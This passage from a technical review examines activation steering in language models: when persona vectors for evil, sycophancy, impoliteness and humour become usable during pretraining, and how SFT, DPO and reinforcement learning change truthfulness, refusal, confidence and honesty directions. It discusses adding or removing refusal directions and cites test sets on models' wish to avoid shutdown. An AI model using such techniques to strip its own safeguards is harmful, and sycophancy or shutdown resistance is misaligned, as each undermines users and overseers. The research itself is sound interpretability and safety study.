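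As training continues, the model separates the concept more widely, and the differences become (2, ±3) and then (4, ±3). The difference in means points the same way throughout. The principal component points along the topic direction until the concept coordinate exceeds 3, then switches to the concept direction, so its cosine similarity with the previous checkpoint's component falls from 1 to 0. Steering with the principal component would start to work at that point, even though the model changed gradually.

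This is an inference, but She and colleagues report a pattern that fits it. In early checkpoints, the first principal component accounted for about as much of the variation as the next few did, and its share grew during pretraining. They attribute the failure of early steering to noise in the vectors, but noise alone would not explain a drop, because vectors made of noise would already differ from one checkpoint to the next.

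Two details of the calculation could also matter. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same axis, so software might return v at one checkpoint and −v at the next. Standard software also subtracts the average difference before finding the axis, which in the example above would remove the concept entirely unless the researcher first swapped the order within some pairs. She and colleagues do not say how they handled either detail.

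Another study of the same family of models suggests that concepts become separable early. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes on all 360 public checkpoints of Amber, a seven-billion-parameter sibling of Crystal. The probes classified sentences by five properties, including truth and toxicity. Their accuracy rose early in pretraining and fluctuated after that. But when She and colleagues computed ID scores for emotions in Amber, they saw a pattern like the one in Crystal.

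The two groups studied different concepts and used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable. A probe uses labels to find the direction that best separates the examples, even if that direction accounts for little of the variation. The Intervention Detector finds a concept only once it accounts for more of the variation in the pairs than anything else does. The late event in Crystal may therefore be the concept becoming the main axis of variation, well after a probe could have found it.

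One could test this explanation directly by computing a difference in means from the same 256 pairs at every checkpoint and steering with that instead. She et al. report that difference-in-means vectors can give similar maps of ID scores, which is some evidence against the explanation, but they left the effect on steering for later work.

### Early onset in OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a newer model in the OLMo family, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. More than half come from the first 100 billion tokens. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. They call the direction for each trait a persona vector.

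The researchers avoid fine-tuning by giving the model text to continue. One prompt describes a man named Alex as set on causing harm, then begins a sentence about him finding his neighbour's lost wallet. A contrasting prompt describes him as kind. Each trait has 20 such situations and five ways of describing Alex. GPT-4.1-mini scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that score above 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of continuations, averaged over all generated tokens.

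To steer, they add the vector at a single layer while the model continues 20 new prompts that contain nothing about Alex's character, ten times each. They set the vector's strength as a fraction of the activation's usual length, using 0.5 for three of the traits and 0.3 for humour. They measure success by how much the judge's trait score rises compared with unsteered text.

The vectors began to work at about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model either wrote incoherent text or failed to express the trait when prompted, so the researchers could not extract a vector, though the directions may already have formed. At 21 billion tokens, they asked the model to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors. The unsteered model wrote that he made products nobody else could make, while the model steered with the evil vector wrote that he killed the competitors.

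The timing differed by trait. Steering towards evil reached its full effect almost as soon as the researchers could measure it, while steering towards humour had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. They suggest that evil is common online and simple to imitate, whereas humour takes skills that the model was still acquiring. This is a guess, because they did not count examples of either trait in the training data. It would fit the link between exposure and linear structure that Merullo and colleagues found for facts.

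A strong push in any direction might disturb the text enough to raise a trait score. To check this, the researchers tried random directions and vectors computed from examples with randomly switched labels, both at the same strength as the real vectors. At five checkpoints, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as these controls, so random disturbance does not explain why steering begins to work early.

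The pattern also held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Persona vectors already worked at its first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of pretraining. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo-3, so when a trait becomes steerable depends on the model as well as on the trait.

### Steering with a direction that is still moving

The earliest persona vector that could be extracted from OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. The similarity rose steadily after that. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were very similar throughout, but they differed most early on, even though the early checkpoints were only 4 to 20 billion tokens apart and later ones were more than a trillion apart. The change per token therefore fell even more than the change between neighbouring checkpoints.

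A cosine of 0.3 is both high and low. It is about 19 times the standard deviation for random directions, which is 1/√4,096, or 0.016. But if we split an early vector of length 1 into a part along the final direction and a part across it, the lengths are

along: 0.3  across: √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95

Most of the early vector is therefore perpendicular to the final direction. At a strength of 0.5, it would move an activation by 0.15 of the activation's length along the final direction and 0.48 perpendicular to it.

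The comparison with random directions also sets the baseline too low. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated vectors from the same model may have a cosine well above 0.016. Vectors for other traits would be a better baseline. The vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the two may be intertwined.

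The evil vector also varied within a single checkpoint, depending on the kind of text it came from. The researchers also extracted it from dialogues and short stories. In the finished base model, the three kinds of text gave vectors with pairwise cosines below 0.5, although each vector could steer the other kinds of text. Almost all of pretraining therefore changed the evil vector only somewhat more than changing the prompt format did. Changing the judge from GPT-4.1-mini to DeepSeek-V4-Flash had much less effect, with a cosine of at least 0.93 between the two versions of each trait's vector.

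Some of the change in the vectors may come from the text rather than the model's representations, because each checkpoint generates its own examples. Evil continuations became more sadistic early in training, and sycophantic ones became more direct. A vector computed from more sadistic text would probably differ even if the model still represented evil the same way. Running one fixed set of continuations through every checkpoint would separate the two causes.

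Growing weights can also make successive checkpoints look more alike. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) followed 104 checkpoints of T5-base, an earlier language model. The length of its weights, taken as a single vector, grew with the square root of the number of training steps, while the cosine between successive checkpoints approached 1. An update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so directions can appear to settle partly because the weights have grown.

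This change in direction matters most when a vector extracted at one checkpoint is used at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that early vectors still steered later models, including the chat model post-trained from OLMo-3, and that vectors from later checkpoints steered the chat model more strongly. If only the component along the final direction counted, a rise in cosine from 0.3 to 1 would more than triple the effect. Steering with the final vector at a strength of 0.15 could test this, because it produces the same shift along the final direction as the early vector and none perpendicular to it. If the early vector still steered better, its perpendicular component would have to be contributing.

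Qian and colleagues found that a truthfulness vector from Amber's halfway checkpoint steered AmberChat, the finished chat model, about as well as AmberChat's own vector. They computed the older vector as a difference in means and added it to AmberChat. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 39 to 73 per cent. AmberChat's own vector raised it to 70 per cent. The 3-point difference means little because they chose the layer and strength by searching over several values. The older vector also lowered accuracy on a two-choice test about stereotypes from 54 to 50 per cent, which is chance level.

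An early feature direction can work for steering even when it is useless as a replacement for the current one. Stecher and colleagues damaged the finished model by resetting SAE feature directions to their early values, which seems to conflict with these results. However, resetting a direction removes the current one, which later layers rely on. Adding an early vector leaves the current directions in place and only has to move the activations far enough along the right one.

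### Growing activations and fixed strengths

A push of fixed size has less effect on a longer activation, because each layer of a typical transformer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. A push of 40 units would be 80 per cent of the length of a 50-unit activation, but only 20 per cent of the length of a 200-unit one.

Activations get longer during training. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that in models with 1.3 billion parameters and the standard arrangement of layers, activation lengths rose quickly in the first 20,000 steps and grew exponentially from layer to layer. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) found that the vectors which layers add to the residual stream kept growing late in training, and attributes this to the rescaling, which lets the whole stream grow without changing what later layers receive. Lengths also varied greatly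 between OLMo-3 checkpoints, especially early ones, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues stated their steering strengths as fractions.

She and colleagues used the same fixed number at every checkpoint. If Crystal's activations grew as those of other models do, the push was relatively strong early in training and relatively weak later. This could explain why steering towards correct answers did harm at first and helped later, since a push that is too strong damages the model's other computations. The late onset of anger is harder to explain this way. A weakening push should make steering harder over time, unless the early push was so strong that it made the text incoherent and the judge saw no anger in it. Neither She and colleagues nor Crystal's developers report its activation lengths, so this remains untested.

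It is also not entirely clear which number they used. They give 40 for all experiments in their method section, but write in the limitations that effects were most pronounced at about 10 for Crystal and 3 for Amber. They mention differences in internal scaling as a possible reason for the gap between the two models, but did not investigate it.

Their examples from CrystalChat suggest that the right strength lies in a narrow range. In each, the model replies to a user who no longer likes it. With the happiness vector at strength 40 on the last seven layers, the reply is calm and asks what went wrong. On the last eleven layers, it sounds delighted. On the last fifteen, it barely responds to the message and invites the user to celebrate. Each layer passes its additions on to the next, so steering more layers has a stronger overall effect.

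The examples listed under anger, apparently mislabelled "sadness", contain abuse when only seven layers are steered. Anger may therefore need weaker steering than happiness. If the strength needed for each emotion falls gradually during training, a test at one fixed strength would detect anger first and make each emotion seem to become steerable suddenly. The order in which emotions became steerable would then partly reflect the choice of strength. Testing several strengths at every checkpoint would show whether this is right.

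The ID score has a similar weakness, since doubling the activation's length doubles the score even if its angle to v stays the same. The definition includes no rescaling, but the heatmaps appear to use some, since the scores She and colleagues quote are around 0.8. Growth in activation length could explain part of the rise in scores over training and part of why scores are higher in later layers.

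Stating the strength as a fraction only partly solves the problem. In Apertus, steering toward evil at a strength of 0.5 made text from the earlier checkpoints incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards. The published curve for evil combines results from both strengths, so a rise in the effect at 4.2 trillion tokens could come from the increase in strength.

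### Explaining the gap in timing

Percentages of training are not comparable between the two studies, because they probably cover different parts of pretraining. *Crystal* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two main phases. The first used 345 billion tokens, about 95 per cent of them natural language. The second used 927 billion tokens, 63 per cent of them code, and took 214,387 steps. She and colleagues list checkpoints at 7.00, 13.99 and 20.99 per cent of training, which match 15,000, 30,000 and 45,000 of those steps, so their percentages probably cover only the second phase.

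This suggests that their series covers only the second phase, although neither paper states this. Scores on ARC-Challenge support the inference. Tao and colleagues report 42.8 per cent at the end of the first phase, then a slight fall after the data changed, and 47.4 per cent at the end of the second. The series from She and colleagues starts at 37.8 per cent and ends at 47.3.

If so, their first Crystal checkpoint had already been trained on about 410 billion tokens, and anger became steerable at about 975 billion. Persona vectors could steer OLMo-3 towards evil after 13 billion. The disagreement is therefore real, since Crystal still could not be steered towards anger after about 30 times as much text.

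The learning rate also fell 64-fold during the second phase, and such a fall can improve a model by itself. *Learnable Multipliers* attributes a late rise in its own test scores to a 32-fold cut. Crystal was still learning to answer multiple-choice questions, too. With five worked examples in the prompt, its score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, rose from 26 per cent, close to chance, at the end of the first phase to 48 per cent at the end of the second. Steering towards correct answers could hardly have helped before the model could use the format.

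The two studies also differ in at least five aspects of their design.

| Aspect | She and colleagues | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Evidence that it affects onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Six emotions and correct answers | Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness, humour | Tested: onset varies between concepts in both studies |
| Vector | First principal component of fixed texts | Difference in means of filtered continuations | Tested for ID scores but not for steering |
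| Strength | Fixed number at ten layers | Fraction of activation length at one layer | Untested |
| Fine-tuning before steering | Brief, on dialogue | None for base checkpoints | Tested for ID scores but not for steering |
| Judge's scale | Steered reply of the finished model counts as 10 | Fixed description of the trait, from 0 to 100 | Untested |

The choice of concepts probably explains only part of the gap. Impoliteness, which is close to anger, was already fairly easy to steer in OLMo-3 at 21 billion tokens.

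Fine-tuning on dialogue may have made Crystal harder to steer towards anger, because the vector then has to overcome a chatbot's polite manner. OLMo-3 only had to continue a story about somebody else. She et al. raised and lowered their fine-tuning learning rate tenfold to see how it affected ID scores for correct answers, but did not report the effect on steering towards anger.

The judge's scale also biases the measured onset of steering towards later checkpoints, because an early checkpoint could score low for expressing anger clumsily or in a different style from the finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored coherence separately, so clumsy text could still count as evil. People agreed with their judge 91 per cent of the time about which of two texts showed more of a trait, but these comparisons were easy because the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70.

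The principal component and the fixed strength seem the most likely causes, since either could make steering start working suddenly and late even if the model's progress is gradual. Researchers could test both on Crystal's public checkpoints without training a new model. For now, the persona study gives better evidence about when steering becomes possible, because it compared its vectors with random ones at the same strength. The results from She and colleagues show that a particular steering method can fail for most of a training run even if the model can express the concept.

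### Uneven effects at the end of pretraining

In the finished OLMo-3 base model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil vector raised the judge's score by an average of 11.2 points, from an average of 1.5 without steering. The effect varied widely between answers, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points.

Since unsteered scores were mostly close to zero, few answers could fall by much, and most of the variation must come from answers that rose a great deal. Suppose a share p of answers rises by J points and the rest do not change. The mean change is then pJ and the variance is p(1 − p)J², which match the reported figures if J is about 74 and p is about 0.15. The results are roughly what we would see if the vector made 15 per cent of the answers thoroughly evil and left the rest unchanged. The true distribution is probably less extreme, but perhaps hardly any answer changed by close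 to the average of 11.2 points.

The other combinations of vector and test text gave similar results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues, stories, and all three combined, on each of the three kinds of text. The standard deviation was larger than the mean in all twelve cases, and the same was true in Apertus.

Part of this variation is chance, because the model samples its words at random and wrote ten continuations of each prompt. To separate chance from real differences between prompts, we would need the average effect on each prompt, but the paper reports only the spread over all answers. It reports that spread only for the end of pretraining, so we can't tell whether steering became more consistent after 13 billion tokens.

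## What post-training does to concept directions and to steering

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, could weaken steering in two ways. It could replace a concept direction, so that a steering vector from the base model no longer works, or it could keep the direction but change how strongly the model's behaviour responds to it.

Write E(a → b) for the effect that a vector extracted from model a has on the behaviour of model b. Two ratios then separate the questions:

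survival = E(base → tuned) / E(tuned → tuned)

response = E(tuned → tuned) / E(base → base)

A survival near 1 means the old vector steers the tuned model as well as a new one does. The two vectors may still point in different directions, because different vectors can have the same effect. A response below 1 means the tuned model is harder to steer, even with a new vector.

### Three kinds of post-training

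Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good replies, raising the probability of each token in those replies. The training data contains no examples of bad replies, so SFT discourages them only indirectly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred reply g and a rejected reply b. It minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

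Here π is the model's current probability of a reply, π₀ is its probability before DPO began, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to the bracketed term. That term is how much the log-odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one have changed since DPO began. DPO therefore pushes the model away from specific replies that somebody has marked as worse.

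In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and receives a reward for each. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below. If 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

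### Truthfulness and refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) swapped truthfulness vectors between three versions of Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the vectors survive post-training. The versions were Meta's base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base. Each prompt showed four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a fifth for the model to label, such as "The city of New York is in the United States." The truthfulness vector is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at the last token. They computed it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

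Steering should make the model label false statements TRUE and true statements FALSE. If D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect on false statements is the share of the possible rise that steering achieves:

effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

For example, a rise in D from −0.6 to 0.8 gives an effect of 1.4/1.6, or about 0.88. The measure for true statements mirrors this one.

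They computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then added it to the model's activations on 100 other harmless requests and counted the replies that opened with a phrase such as "I can't". Without steering, these models refused at most 1 per cent of the harmless requests.

| Source of vector → model steered | Truthfulness effect, mean of six sets | Share of harmless requests refused |
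|---|---|---|
| Base → base | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| SFT → SFT | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Base → SFT | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Instruct → Instruct | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Base → Instruct | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| SFT → Instruct | not reported | 0.98 |

The truthfulness vector persisted through post-training, and the model's response to it hardly changed. On every set of statements, the base model's vector scored within 0.04 of the tuned model's own vector, and it did slightly better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so the base model's vectors may have done better only because they were longer.

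The test is also narrow. The model is about to write TRUE or FALSE at the last token, so the vector may partly represent the coming word rather than the truth of the statement. The AmberChat result from the previous section is some evidence against this, because an older truthfulness vector improved answers to questions instead of changing labels.

Refusal gave a different result. The Instruct model's own vector made it refuse everything, so the response to refusal steering rose from 0.59 in the base model to 1. The base model's vector had almost no effect on the Instruct model, and survival fell to 0.08.

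Adding the base model's refusal direction to the SFT model produced refusals on 85 per cent of harmless requests. Du and colleagues conclude that the direction transfers poorly to both tuned models, which is too strong for the SFT model. Their conclusion also rests on a second test, in which removing the base direction made almost no difference to either tuned model. It seems that the base direction can produce refusal in the SFT model without being the direction that model normally uses.

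Other researchers have found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The base model refused only about a fifth of harmful requests, so a vector computed from its activations on harmful and harmless requests may mainly represent harmfulness. If so, that would explain why the refusal direction changed but the truthfulness direction did not. The base model could already judge whether statements were true, but had not yet learned to refuse consistently.

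Different organisations post-trained the SFT model and Meta's Instruct model separately, on different data. Yet the SFT model's refusal vector worked almost perfectly on the Instruct model. The two runs therefore produced directions with nearly the same effect, so the new direction is probably not specific to one run.

The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the tuned models. This similarity did not reliably indicate whether the base direction would still work after tuning, since it worked on one tuned model and failed on the other. The researchers searched all layers and token positions for the most effective direction. If the search picked a different layer for each model, part of the low similarity would come from the difference in layers rather than from the tuning.

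### Confidence

Many assistants overstate their confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without solving it. They gave a base model each question under 11 instructions, some encouraging high confidence and some low. To compute the vector, they took the difference between the mean activations for ratings above 75 and below 25 within each question, then averaged these differences across questions. This avoided comparing easy questions with hard ones.

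They then added the base model's vector to the instruct model from the same family. The table gives the average stated confidence at each steering strength, with strength measured as a fraction of the activation's usual length.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 38.6 | 11.4 | 37.6 |
| −0.5 | 75.5 | 39.2 | 46.7 |
| −0.25 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 |
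| 0 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.25 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 80.5 |
| 0.5 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 86.6 |
| 0.75 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 90.2 |

Confidence rose at every step in all three models. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to raise confidence when steering one way and lower it when steering the other, so some of the base model's direction must have survived. We can't say how much, because Miao and Ungar did not compare these results with the instruct models' own vectors.

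In Llama's instruct model, steering at a strength of −0.25 lowered confidence by only 2 points, but going on to −0.5 lowered it by another 47. In the base model, on maths problems, each of the three steps down in strength lowered confidence by 8 to 11 points. Post-training may have moved the model to a region where weak steering has little effect but stronger steering has a large one.

This comparison needs some caution because the two sets of figures may come from different questions. Llama-3.1-8B's unsteered confidence on the MMLU exam is also 48.5 in one of their experiments and 18.7 in another, and they don't explain the difference.

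### Reasoning vectors

Steering vectors can also be trained. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added a vector, initially all zeros, to the output of each layer, froze the model's weights, and trained only the vectors, using reinforcement learning on maths problems. They then moved the trained vectors between models of the same family. They report the recipient's improvement as a fraction of what it gained from its own vectors. When the transferred vectors come from the base model, this fraction is the survival ratio defined above.

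| Family | Base model's vectors in the instruct model | Instruct model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Each of the two Qwen families also includes a maths model, and transfers to and from these models were more erratic. The maths model's vectors gave the 7B base model 0.74 of the gain it got from its own vectors, but made the 7B instruct model worse (−0.34). Across all 14 transfers between different models, the median was 0.34.

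In all three families, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruct model than the other way. Du and colleagues found the same asymmetry with activations for factual statements. Copying them from the base model to the tuned model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and develops new ones that the base model cannot use. The same may be true of reasoning vectors.

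But the fractions depend on how much the recipient model gains from its own vectors. An instruct model that already solves most of the problems it can solve may gain only a few points from them, so even a tiny improvement from borrowed vectors would be a large fraction of that gain.

It is also unclear whether these vectors represent reasoning. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly raised the probability of starting an answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors at other layers did more than this, but part of what transfers between models may still be a useful way of opening an answer.

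### Persona vectors after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

The results so far compare a base model with a finished one. OLMo-3-7B allows a finer comparison because its developers published the model after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered each of these three models with its own persona vectors and with vectors from pretraining checkpoints. They scaled each steering vector to the length of the steered model's activations, so differences in activation length can't explain differences between stages.

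When each model was steered with its own vectors, SFT reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness and increased it for evil, sycophancy and humour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the effect fell for impoliteness because the example replies used for SFT are polite. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell during DPO.

Vectors from pretraining behaved similarly. Their effects changed unevenly at SFT, fell most at DPO, and fell slightly further after reinforcement learning. They still steered the final model, so the persona directions had survived even though the model responded less to them. The researchers present the effects at each stage as plots, so the size of each drop is hard to state.

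Part of the change at SFT may come from the test format, because the base model was given text to continue, while the tuned models were asked questions in a chat format. The paper suggests that the rise for evil at SFT occurs because vectors are easier to extract from tuned models. This could explain the results with each model's own vectors, but not a rise with vectors from pretraining, which were extracted before SFT. The change in format is a more likely cause, but it can't explain the drop at DPO, because the models before and after DPO were both tested in the chat format.

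DPO itself may not be responsible for the drop, however, because each stage brings new data as well as a new training objective. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop to preference data that marks harmful content as worse. To separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, one would have to train the SFT model further on only the preferred replies from the DPO data, then compare it with the model trained by DPO on the full pairs.

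Apertus-8B has also had preference training, but its instruct model showed less suppression overall than OLMo-3's. Evil was an exception, as vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus instruct model. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy from the same period mostly still worked.

This exception does not fit well with the idea that stable directions steer reliably. Persona vectors drifted less over the published Apertus checkpoints than over those of OLMo-3, partly because the Apertus series starts later in training. Yet the early evil vectors steered OLMo-3's final model but not Apertus's. Either the change in the last part of pretraining was small but important, or the Apertus instruct model is so hard to steer toward evil that only the best vectors have a visible effect.

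### Honesty steering in the same models

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) studies OLMo-3 at the same stages, but steers it with a small trained adapter that rotates and rescales some of the model's weight matrices, rather than by adding a vector. Setting the adapter's strength to +1 should make the model more honest, and setting it to −1 should make it less honest. Clark trains the adapter on 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest, and tests it on 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas. In some of these, honesty conflicts with another value such as loyalty.

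Clark's score, called Steering F1, starts from the answers that steering flips between yes and no. On questions about honesty, some flips go the intended way ("correct") and others the opposite way ("wrong"). Flips on control questions, such as one about a favourite colour, count as "arbitrary". With each quantity as a share of the relevant questions, the core of the score is

net = max(0, correct − wrong)

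P = net / (net + arbitrary)

R = net

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If steering flips 10 per cent of honesty answers the intended way and 2 per cent the wrong way, and also flips 8 per cent of control answers, then net is 0.08, P is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.14, or 14 on Clark's 100-point scale. Clark also gives flips more weight when the model was confident before steering, and lowers the score when steering shifts probabilities only weakly.

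OLMo-3's post-training has two branches, each with its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch trains the model for chat and safety, and the Think branch trains it to reason about problems with checkable answers.

| Stage | Instruct: Steering F1 | Instruct: honesty answers flipped | Think: Steering F1 | Think: honesty answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.8 | 5.3% | 4.2 | 9.6% |
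| DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 | 3.6% |
| Final model | 0.3 | 2.5% | 6.4 | 14.5% |

The base model scored 0.0. Clark suggests the model may not follow instructions well enough for the test, which seems likely because persona vectors steered the same model when it only had to continue text. The formula also turns any negative net result into zero, so a score of 0.0 doesn't show that steering had no effect.

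All of these scores are low. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B, a much smaller model. The largest difference between any two stages is 6.4, and Clark reports that scores typically vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 7. The noise may be smaller when scores are this low, since variants of the method that scored below 2 on Gemma had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7. But Clark gives no spread for the OLMo-3 scores, so the rise from 1.2 to 6.4 in the Think branch could be partly chance.

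The drop at DPO is more believable because it is about two thirds in both branches and matches what Moskvoretskii and colleagues found for evil and sycophancy. The small decline after reinforcement learning in the Instruct branch also matches their results.

Clark hypothesises that the cause is safety training adding filters near the output that block attempts to change the model's persona, while reasoning training keeps its internal structure flexible, but did not test this. The two branches differ in their data at every stage, and the Think branch already scored higher after SFT, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

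### Comparing training methods directly

Released models rarely allow a clean comparison of post-training methods, so Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained their own. They applied three methods to each of three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen copy of the original model.

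The two kinds of SFT used the same prompts, 16,000 harmless and 4,000 related to safety. ORPO needs a rejected reply for each prompt, so its 11,179 prompts came from a larger version of the safety data. Differences between ORPO and the two kinds of SFT may therefore come partly from the data.

They computed a refusal direction for each model as a difference in means and compared the directions layer by layer. All three methods moved the direction away from the base model's, which agrees with Du and colleagues' findings. In every family, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from SFT with reasoning. In the later layers of Gemma, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. So a preference method (ORPO) and an imitation method (SFT) can produce similar directions, while changing the form of the training replies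 can produce a rather different one.

The training method also affected how much steering degraded a model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama towards refusal and measured its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions.

| Steering strength | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

None of the training methods made Llama robust to steering. At strength 5, the model trained with reasoning lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 19 for SFT and 17 for ORPO. Even before steering, all three models were fairly close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and accuracy far below that level suggests that a model has stopped giving usable answers.

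Gemma's accuracy hardly changed at steering strengths up to 20, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that Gemma represents safety separately from other abilities. But they did not express strength as a fraction of activation length, so the same strength may have changed Gemma's activations proportionally less than those of other models. Their comparison of methods within one model family is therefore more reliable than their comparison of families, although fine-tuning could also change activation lengths.

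In Gemma, steering towards refusal lowered the rate of harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points after SFT with reasoning, but by only 8 after ordinary SFT. Both figures are for steering at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations. Without steering, the two models gave harmful answers at broadly similar rates, 39 and 44 per cent, on a larger set of prompts. The ORPO model gave harmful answers to only 3.4 per cent of those prompts before steering, so steering could not have lowered its rate much, whatever the model's internal structure.

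Between two runs under the same conditions, the Gemma ORPO model switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, so small differences in these results deserve little weight. ORPO also differs from DPO, so the results can't confirm that the DPO method caused the drop in OLMo-3.

### How a surviving direction can lose its effect

A model can respond less to a direction without the direction changing at all. Suppose that before DPO, an unsteered model has a propensity of −1 for sycophantic over honest replies, and that a steering vector adds 3. If we count only these two kinds of reply, the logistic function gives their probabilities:

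before DPO: σ(−1) ≈ 27%, σ(−1 + 3) ≈ 88%

after DPO: σ(−6) ≈ 0.2%, σ(−6 + 3) ≈ 5%

In the second line, DPO has lowered the unsteered propensity to −6. The vector still adds 3, so steerability, defined earlier as a slope in logits, is unchanged. But the share of sycophantic replies rises by less than 5 percentage points instead of 61. To bring that share back to 88 per cent, the operator would need to add 8, which might make the text incoherent.

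DPO trains the model to make this kind of shift, because the bracketed term in its loss is a change in log-odds. The model can make the shift without erasing the concept or rotating its direction. The shift is also consistent with how Llama's instruct model responded to the confidence vector, which had little effect at a small strength and a large effect at a larger one.

Post-training could also reduce the slope. Later layers might change so that they pass on less of the push, or the output vectors for the two answers might move closer to perpendicular to it. The filters that Clark hypothesises near the output would be a change of this kind. The persona study measured each stage using judges' scores at a single strength, which can't distinguish a lower starting point from a smaller slope. Measuring propensity at several strengths after each stage would distinguish them.

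The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If only the starting point has moved, pushing harder along the old direction could restore the effect, as long as the text stays coherent. If the slope has fallen close to zero, pushing harder would mostly damage the text, and the operator would need another vector or another layer.

A direction that stays stable through post-training doesn't always remain as easy to steer with. The directions for evil and sycophancy survived OLMo-3's post-training, but their effects shrank. Llama's refusal direction changed, yet refusal became easier to induce. More training may not make a model easier to steer, even towards a concept whose direction has settled, so measuring steerability on the base model can't replace measuring it on the finished assistant.

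## How consistently steering works across inputs and prompts

Steering can be unreliable even in a finished chat model, whose concept directions no longer change. Tan and colleagues computed steering vectors from some of the questions in a dataset and tested them on the others, one question at a time. The vectors often failed to push the model the intended way.

### Spread across inputs

They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, on 40 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset targets one trait or belief, such as an interest in science or a desire not to be shut down, and most have 1,000 questions. They computed the vector from 40 per cent of the questions, used 10 per cent to choose settings such as the layer, and tested steering on the other 50 per cent. For each test question, they calculated the slope of propensity across seven steering strengths.

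The slopes varied widely within every dataset. They formed a single cluster well above zero in the most steerable datasets, such as one about whether the model would accept a new goal no more dangerous than its current one. In less steerable datasets, such as one about preferring small immediate rewards, the slopes more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

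Although a random vector would also move about half of the inputs the wrong way, the two separate clusters mean that the steering vector has strong effects in opposite directions, which cancel out in the average.

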